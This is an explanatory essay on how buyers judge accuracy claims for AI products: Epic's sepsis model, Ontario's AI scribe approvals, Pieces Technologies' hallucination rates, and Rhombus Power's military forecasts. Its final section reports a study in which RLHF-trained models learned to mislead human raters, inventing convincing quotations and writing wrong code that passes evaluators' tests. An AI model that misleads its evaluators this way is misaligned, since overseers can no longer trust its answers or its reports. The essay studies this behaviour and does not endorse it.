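Epic released a second version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version, and Epic has since objected to judging the new version by the first one's results. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the company said hospitals using the update had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives.

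Independent tests published in 2026 largely support Epic on this. The largest is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the 2021 study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States without showing staff the scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did the same at three Boston-area hospitals, but with a version that had not been trained locally.

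| Test of version 2 | Hospital visits | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

Epic reports 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time outsiders have found about the same accuracy as Epic did. Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site.

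The new version seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first relevant test or antibiotic order, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. Before the first lactate order, however, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. They overlook this fall in their discussion, where they report no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis.

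Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so their test left out anyone whose sepsis doctors never treated. They also followed Epic's advice to disregard scores in the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder.

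Most studies judge the alarm by a patient's highest score, but staff have to respond to each alert as it comes. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score predicted the onset of sepsis within the next eight hours. By this measure, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 when they judged individual scores over eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference, but the two groups calculated the AUC differently.

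The better version has been slow to replace the old one. In August 2025, nearly three years after the redesign, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

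## Accuracy claims and purchasing scores for AI medical note-taking

Doctors spend much of their working time writing notes, and many now use an AI scribe to write the first draft. A scribe records the consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a note with the patient's symptoms, the doctor's findings and the treatment plan. Similar products summarise a hospital patient's chart for the next doctor or nurse.

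Errors in these notes are hard to see because invented details read as smoothly as true ones and missing details leave no gap. According to *For the record*, a review of the research, evaluators often prefer AI-drafted notes and score them well for organisation and thoroughness, although the notes can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's care.

A doctor who checks a draft note straight after the consultation still remembers what the patient said, but a nurse who relies on a chart summary would have to read the whole chart to check it, which is the work the summary is meant to save. Even a doctor who was in the room has little chance of noticing an interpreter's mistakes in the notes if they needed the interpreter to understand the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20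 mistakes. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of them, and the other's repeated 12.

### Ontario's scorecard

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes in April 2025. Doctors and other health-care providers can buy from this list or choose a product that is not on it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose the vendors.

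Bidders first declared that they met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so went on to a second stage, where they could earn up to 530 points and needed 371, or 70%, to pass:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
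| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for accuracy and still pass. The average approved vendor scored 405 out of 530 points, and would have passed without the 12 it earned for accuracy because the pass mark was 371. Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a vendor that earned none of them needed full marks on everything else to pass.

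Approved vendors lost an average of 23 points on presence in Ontario and 8 on accuracy. In another tender with the same weights, a company could therefore gain more points from local offices and partnerships than from perfect notes. A government may have good reasons to favour local companies, but a doctor can't tell from a vendor's location whether its scribe records the right drug.

The audit does not show that any vendor neglected accuracy because of these weights. The vendors had working products when they bid, and their customers may have given accuracy more weight than the agency's scorecard did.

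### How a small weight hides a large difference

If accuracy makes up only 4% of a purchasing score, a vendor that scores 0 for accuracy can beat one that scores 100. In an invented example, Vendor A scores 100 out of 100 for accuracy and 70 on everything else, while Vendor B scores 0 for accuracy and 75 on everything else. Vendor B's weighted total is 72, and Vendor A's is 71.2.

- Vendor A: 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 70 = 71.2
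- Vendor B: 0.04 × 0 + 0.96 × 75 = 72

Vendor B wins, although its notes earned no points. If the buyer instead approves every vendor that scores at least 70, as Ontario did, both vendors join the list. A doctor who sees only the list cannot tell them apart, just as Akerlof's car buyers could not tell good cars from bad ones.

A slightly higher weight would reverse this result, but real vendors seldom differ so much. If one vendor leads by *a* points on accuracy and the other leads by *b* points on everything else, the more accurate vendor wins only if the weight on accuracy is greater than

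b / (a + b)

For Vendors A and B, the accuracy weight must exceed 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the accuracy scores were 90 and 60 instead, the weight would have to exceed 5/35, or about 14%. If the less accurate vendor also led by 10 points on the other criteria instead of 5, the weight would have to exceed 25%. A buyer who cares about accuracy cannot choose a safe weight without some idea of how much the products differ. A minimum score for accuracy, which the Auditor General also recommended, would exclude Vendor B regardless of the weight.

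### What the test notes contained

The 20 points for accuracy depended on a single exercise. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. They found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors:

- Nine scribes invented information. Some notes included blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and others contained a finding of "no masses" that did not come from the recording.
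- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures show how many scribes made an error at least once, but two recordings are too few to show how often each scribe makes errors. The Auditor General of Ontario also did not compare the notes with ones written by doctors, who make mistakes too. Still, if twelve of twenty scribes get a drug wrong in a test of two conversations, the error is unlikely to be rare.

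In an August summary of a discussion of the audit, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. The scribes have probably improved since then.

The test may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they were, because the vendors produced the notes without Supply Ontario watching. They signed a declaration that nobody had edited the notes, but a vendor could still have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 30% of its notes, and each attempt is independent. The chance that five attempts all contain a serious error is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so a vendor able to recognise a note without one could nearly always submit such a note. The Auditor General described this as a risk but did not report that any vendor had done it. The many errors in the submitted notes suggest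 that most vendors either did not try or did not notice the errors.

### What approval told doctors

Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future. It argued that the mandatory requirements and the points together already gave these criteria enough weight. A strict requirement can matter more than any number of points, but the argument is weaker because the agency relied mainly on vendors' own declarations instead of checking the mandatory requirements itself. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no independent security audit or certificate, and five did not submit the required assessments of privacy and security risks.

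The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, emphasised that the errors occurred during the agency's review of the scribes, not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. But these tests were the agency's most direct evidence of how the scribes would perform in appointments, and it approved all 20 vendors despite the results.

Doctors then treated approval as a sign of quality. Two Ontario family doctors wrote in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) that physicians had been assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". Wentworth's point about consultants applies here, since doctors who could not judge the scribes relied on an agency to do it, and the agency relied largely on the vendors.

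One approved vendor's advertising shows how little approval could guarantee. In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, Giancola and Vescera reported that the site for a scribe called ADGScribe carried testimonials from two doctors who do not appear to exist. The reporters found neither name in the Canadian physician registers they searched, and they found the same portraits elsewhere under other names. The company did not respond to their questions. Nothing suggests that the testimonials influenced Supply Ontario, but a doctor comparing products on the approved list could have read them.

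About 5,000 Ontario physicians were using AI scribes by June 2026, and the health minister's office told Giancola and Vescera that it knew of no reports of patient harm. That is only partly reassuring, because if a note leaves out a patient's depression and a second doctor later prescribes the wrong treatment, neither may trace the mistake to the scribe. Doctors interviewed by JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, said scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes, and that they free up time for patients. Ontario told doctors in its guidelines to review every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

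### How often scribes get things wrong

Estimates of scribes' error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. One of the most detailed comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write notes on 25 mock consultations in 18 different ways, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

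The doctors found 191 sentences with hallucinations, of which 84 were major. They also found 1,712 omissions, of which 286 were major. The same notes can therefore produce very different headline figures:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences with any hallucination | 1.47% |
| Sentences with a major hallucination | 0.65% |
| Major hallucinations per 100 notes | 19 |
| Major hallucinations and omissions per 100 notes | 82 |

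A vendor could truthfully advertise the second figure, while a doctor might care most about the last. Major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations, and a hallucination rate does not count omissions.

Small changes to the software also greatly changed the number of major hallucinations. With one set of instructions, the 25 notes contained four. A revised set reduced this to one, but adding a step that first broke the transcript into separate facts raised the number of major hallucinations to 25. A vendor might make such a change in a routine update, and a hospital that had tested the earlier version would not know that its test results were out of date.

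The researchers tested both good and bad designs, so the average across all 18 versions is not the error rate of any product. The study also comes from Tortus, a company that sells AI scribes. The best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. Asgari and colleagues put the rate for those notes at one error and four omissions per note, or more. A scribe that makes many errors may therefore still write better notes than a tired doctor.

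Other tests have found errors, but their results are hard to compare. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six primary care products it compared. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used images as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated conversations about patients' medicines. That is only 2%, but the errors included eight wrong drug names, and one note recorded no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

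Hospitals that run their own trials often rely on users to find the mistakes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally rated 356 of them, or about 5%. Ratings like these can reveal common problems but are a poor way to find rare and dangerous ones.

### One severe error in 100,000

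Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises hospital patients' charts. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The company later advertised a rate below one in 100,000, a hundred times lower, and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same figure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

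The product may have improved that much. The chief executive said in the 2023 announcement that the error rate was falling rapidly. But the announcement did not define "severe", so a hospital could not tell what the rate measured or whether a later figure measured the same thing. The announcement's opening lines also gave the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign, and a reader who took this for a percentage would have thought the error rate was a hundred times lower than the company claimed.

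The definition of a major error matters because clinicians can reasonably disagree about which errors are severe. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a summary that wrongly says a patient was vomiting, which could lead to the wrong treatment. The same false statement about the patient's wife probably would not. Many errors fall between these two in severity. Asgari and colleagues counted an error as major if it *could* change diagnosis or treatment. Abridge, another vendor, counts an error as major only if it would most likely harm a patient's care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. An invented order for a harmless blood test might be major by the first definition but not by the second.

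Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 summaries contain 1,000 errors. Of those errors, 400 could change a patient's treatment, and one would probably cause permanent injury. The vendor could accurately report a severe error rate of 0.4% or 0.001%, depending on whether it defines a severe error as one that could change treatment or one that would probably cause permanent injury.

A hospital could hardly have checked the lower rate itself. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one summary in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes per summary, one person working full-time would need more than twelve years. Checking 300 summaries without finding a severe error would show only that the rate was probably below 1%.

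Pieces also guaranteed its hallucination rate by contract. A guarantee can set good sellers apart because it is expensive for a seller whose product often fails. But this works only if buyers can detect failures and agree with the seller on what counts as a failure.

### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data when the state began to investigate. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General said in a press release that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The press release did not include the state's own estimate of the error rate or explain how investigators had tested the claim.

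Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, using its own severity classification because the industry had no standard one. It also objected that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the advertised rate was true. The much higher rates in Asgari and colleagues' study do not show whether it was true either, because that study covered a different task and used a broader definition, and Pieces had people supervising its system.

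Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes, but Pieces paid none. Instead, it accepted rules about what it tells customers. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises the main ones:

- For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
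- It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy or how it tests them, or conceal payments to people who endorse them.
- It must tell customers about the products' known limits, the risks to patients, and any kinds of misuse that make errors more likely.

The rule on endorsements matters because hospitals often seek advice from other hospitals, some of which have a stake in the product. About a week before the settlement, Pieces announced a $25 million funding round in which two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, were prominent investors.

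The duty to explain each measure would let a hospital check whether "severe" covers the errors it most wants to avoid. It would not make vendors' rates comparable, because each vendor may still choose its own definition. The hospital also has to trust Pieces's own count unless the company chooses the independent audit.

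## Selling predictive AI to US military commands

A military command that buys forecasts of foreign attacks has little to check them against, because most of the attacks it worries about never happen. Rhombus Power, a company in Palo Alto, California, sells such forecasts to the US government and its allies. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, published in October 2026 by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examines how the company won business, using emails, military assessments, and accounts from officials and former employees.

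### What the company said it had forecast

According to POGO, Rhombus said that its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India, often weeks ahead. Its best-known claim is that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Several versions of this claim have appeared:

- Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, an Associated Press (AP) article, reported that Rhombus predicted the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty.
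- Anshu Roy, the chief executive, said the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day", as POGO reports.
- In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, Roy called the forecast "accurate within 12 hours".

These could all be true, because a forecaster can revise a date as the event approaches. But naming the day would be astonishing four months ahead and not in the final week, when the US government was publicly warning of an attack. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know which date Rhombus gave and when.

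A buyer would also need to know what others expected at the time. Russia's troop build-up in spring 2021 had already raised fears of war, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. In October and November, about four months before the invasion, US intelligence watched Russia move large numbers of troops back to the border. Pentagon analysts began to warn that the deployment was much bigger than a bluff would need, according to The Intercept (2022). An 80% forecast in late October would still have been bolder than many allied governments' views, and valuable if Rhombus recorded it then. But a single success is weak evidence of the software's reliability.

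Repeating the claim can make it look better confirmed than it is. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* repeated it as fact. So did an AP caption in BTA's *Intelligence Embracing AI*, under a photograph of Roy on stage with the retired general Stanley McChrystal. Like Bajak's article, these two pieces did not name the client or anyone who had checked the forecast.

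### Who vouched for it

About a dozen prominent national security figures supported Rhombus, POGO reports. One was Michèle Flournoy, a former Obama administration official who advised Rhombus and was managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy. In *AI Is Already at War* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Flournoy credited Rhombus with helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons that had often gone undetected before.

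Former generals and political insiders introduced Roy to officials and praised the products. Emails show that the company also turned to Flournoy when a lucrative deal was at risk. "I need your help getting fully funded at SOCOM," Roy wrote, meaning the US Special Operations Command, and suggested that Flournoy talk to its commander. Critics call this "shadow lobbying". Kyle Rempfer, who wrote the investigation, said in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that government officials find the idea of a "strategic adviser" less alarming.

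An introduction gets a company a meeting but gives no information about how often the company's forecasts come true. An endorsement may give some, depending on what the endorser knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-connected adviser would endorse a good product 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, because advisers seldom test products themselves. If half of all products are good, one endorsement raises the probability that a product is good from 50% to 60%. Twelve endorsers who each formed their own view would raise it to about 99%. But if all twelve relied on the same company briefing, the probability would be 60%, the same as with one endorsement. A commander who sees only a list of names cannot tell which of these situations applies.

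Some of the praise came from officials who had used the company's software, but it was for other work. In 2019, Rhombus analysed the illicit fentanyl trade for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bajak reports that it found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had alone. Brian Drake, who coordinated the project, said that this would have been impossible without AI. *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making*, from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), credits a Rhombus planning tool with producing three times as many viable options and cutting the work from three weeks to a day. These results count in the company's favour, though DIU measured the number of options and the speed, not whether the options led to better decisions.

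Praise for the forecasts often came from people with a connection to the company. They may have sincerely believed in the product, but their support cannot replace a test. For example, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit, runs an annual AI exhibition in Washington, and Rhombus was the exhibition's lead sponsor in 2025 (SCSP, 2025). When Rhombus returned as a sponsor in 2026, SCSP's president praised its "predictive foresight".

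### What the records are said to show

Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised, according to the former employees, officials, emails and military assessments that POGO cites. Military officials warned Rhombus staff, including Roy, several times to stop going around official contracting channels. Staff in at least one command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures.

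POGO also reports, citing a Pentagon notice from September 2025, that Rhombus signed a contract worth up to $200 million. An earlier Air Force agreement had the same maximum. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, a page of contract data, dates that agreement to September 2020 and shows that the Air Force had committed $146 million. The New Republic reported in 2025 that the company was negotiating a five-year extension. The 2020 agreement also bears the name of Guardian, the company's budgeting and planning product, so the $146 million does not measure what the military spent on forecasts.

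In summer 2026, a former Rhombus vice president sued the company, alleging that it failed to report foreign contacts and mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its open-source intelligence products could do. These products, which are based on public or commercially available data, were sold overseas. If the allegation is true, foreign buyers may have believed the software produced information that came from elsewhere.

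Rhombus rejects the allegations. A spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate them. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true or whether the forecasts worked as advertised. A ruling on the suit might not settle whether the forecasts worked, because a company's compliance with rules on classified information doesn't show how well it forecasts.

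### What 78% accuracy means

According to The New Republic, Roy said in an April 2025 podcast interview with SCSP that the company's forecasting platform, Ambient, had made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that about 25,000 were accurate. That works out to about 88 predictions a day, 78% of them accurate.

The 78% figure means little without a base rate, which is how often the predicted events happen anyway. If each prediction answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain navy will start an exercise this week, and the answer is "no" 90% of the time, someone who always says "no" would get 28,800 of the 32,000 right, 3,800 more than Rhombus. If instead every prediction was a warning of a rare event, and such events occur only 5% of the time, guessing would produce about 1,600 correct warnings, and 25,000 would be extraordinary.

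A fair test starts with a log. The forecaster records each prediction before the event, with a deadline and wording exact enough that two people would later agree on whether it came true. Each prediction also needs a probability, because "likely" can mean 55% or 95%. The buyer can then apply a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast it is

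(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The final score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score.

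Finally, the buyer compares the score with that of a simple baseline, such as always stating the base rate. An invented example shows why these steps matter. Of 32,000 possible events, 3,200 (10%) happen. An alarm catches 1,920 of them and raises 5,720 false alerts. It is right 25,000 times in total, the same as Roy's figure.

| Forecaster | Answers right | Events caught | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
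| Always says 0% | 90% | 0% | 0.100 |
| Always says 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.090 |
| Alarm, with alerts meaning 100% and silence 0% | 78% | 60% | 0.219 |
| Same alarm, with alerts meaning 25% and silence 5% | 78% | 60% | 0.083 |

(For the share of answers right, any forecast below 50% counts as a "no", except that an alert counts as a "yes".)

Always predicting "no" gives the most correct answers but no warnings. The alarm catches most events, but only a quarter of its alerts are correct, so it scores very badly when it presents each one as certain. With accurate probabilities attached, the same alerts narrowly beat the baseline. A forecaster who is right 78% of the time could therefore be worth paying for, but a commander could not tell from that percentage alone.

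The consequences of false alerts matter too. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case unconnected with Rhombus, in which a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme set US military plans in motion.

### Why a command may never find out

Forecasting is nearly a credence good for a command, because the events that matter most are rare. If a command faces two major crises a year, a five-year contract covers only ten. A forecaster that catches half of such crises in the long run has a 17% chance of catching at least seven of those ten, which would make it look much better than it is.

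Secrecy makes it harder for buyers to learn from each other's experience. Rhombus says it warns government customers of missile launches but declines to name them, so another buyer cannot easily ask them how many warnings were false. Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for classified systems while giving almost no details of the contracts. A correct warning can also look false if acting on it prevents the event, as with a hospital alarm.

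A company can also wait to see which of its predictions come true and advertise only those. Suppose it issues 100 warnings and each has an independent 3% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the company can build its sales pitch around that one. At the 2025 exhibition, Rhombus invited visitors to watch case studies of its predictions in virtual-reality headsets. By Roy's own count, about 7,000 predictions in 2023 were not accurate, and a visitor cannot tell from a few case studies what those were or how much they mattered.

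Testing would still be easier than these obstacles make it seem, because the company produces 88 predictions a day. A command could log a thousand in under two weeks and score each one when its deadline passed. Roy told Bajak that the platform uses only open-source data, so secrecy need not stop a command from testing predictions about events that become public. Poor scores would be a strong reason to doubt the software, though good scores on routine events would not prove that it can foresee a war.

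### Who made the decision

Military commands are better equipped to judge these products than a small medical practice might be, because they employ intelligence analysts whose job is to judge uncertain warnings. The assessments and staff complaints in POGO's account suggest that some people inside the military did notice problems. On this reading, the people who knew about the problems did not control the purchase. Akerlof's model treats the buyer as one person, but in a command, a technical assessor may know that a product is weak while the commander, who hears from a trusted former colleague, does not.

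The evidence suggests this reading but doesn't establish it. Roy's email shows that the company sought help from higher up, but not that the commander overruled anyone. POGO says only that the campaign of introductions and praise appears to have helped Rhombus stand out. The warnings about contracting channels were about procedure, not accuracy. The deal was in jeopardy, which suggests that someone was able to resist it. Assessors can also be wrong, particularly about an unfamiliar tool that competes with their own work.

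If this reading is right, hiring more experts would have helped only if they could also block or delay a purchase. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, commenting on the Pentagon's contracts with other AI companies, said that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military systems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had sharply cut its agency-wide work on testing major weapons systems. The department also increasingly uses AI to help judge bids (Robles, 2026, *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*), which gives vendors another evaluator to persuade.

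## Does training on human approval teach a model to mislead its raters?

In the procurement cases, people decided what the buyer saw. RLHF could have a similar effect without anyone choosing it, if raters approve convincing mistakes and the model learns to make more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people and found that it happened. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), published in the conference's blog track, argued that faults in the training code may explain much of the result.

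### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues used two small open models with seven billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each model to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning, and compared the model's answers before and after this second step. Their argument depends on keeping three rewards apart:

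- The truth is whether the answer is correct, according to several readers with no time limit or the full set of tests.
- Human judgement is whether a person with limited time believes that the answer is correct.
- The training signal is the automatic score that stands in for human judgement during training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two training signals. One was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. The other was a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments like those the model had to produce.

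There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers trained the programming model on an imitation of human checking instead of actual human approval. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between those verdicts and whether the programs were actually correct was only 0.49.

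### More approval, but not more right answers

Wen and colleagues hired 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 programmers, who were engineering and computer science students familiar with Python. The researchers had already dismissed 20 other recruits, some of whom agreed blindly with the model or cheated. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and a programmer earned between $1 for a confident mistake and $9 for a confident correct verdict. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

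For each task, the evaluators judged both models' answers to 250 questions. Correctness hardly changed, but approval rose in all three settings:

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

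The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model got wrong cannot explain the rate's increase.

The table also shows where the extra approval went. An evaluator can make a mistake by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. If the number of right answers stays the same, then

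extra wrong answers accepted = (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

Out of every 100 answers, readers accepted about 8 more wrong ones after training with the general reward, 11 more with the task-specific reward and 14 more in programming. Nearly all the new approval therefore went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, readers also rejected about 5 more right answers per 100, and more than half of their verdicts were wrong.

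Carelessness does not explain the rise in errors. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the two reading settings, 71% and 76% of the readers got worse, as did 90% of the programmers. But there were only ten programmers, so the evidence from them is thin, and the rise in their error rate only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

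### How wrong answers got through

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained version's were much more convincing. When asked about scientific journals that are free to read, the trained model backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier one sometimes switched from defending answer A to defending B. Errors in the trained model's reasoning were harder to spot.

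In programming, the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though the model had never seen them. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, and rejected the earlier model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their tests instead of reading it.

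Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. The reading model's explanations were not very convincing, and many readers said they were unsure. This comparison suggests that the flawed training signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the earlier models misleading.

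The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on the model trained by RLHF.

### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend this work. When they ran the published code for reading with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model nearly always gave the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. Even before reinforcement learning, the model chose B 88.5% of the time.

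The code kept only about 480 tokens of text, a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 had room for about 4,000 tokens, too few for the longest passages but far more than the code kept. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened passages and asked whether the short version still had enough information to answer the question. It labelled 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as no longer having enough. GPT-4o could make mistakes here too, although it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage.

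The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so it could not check quotations and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

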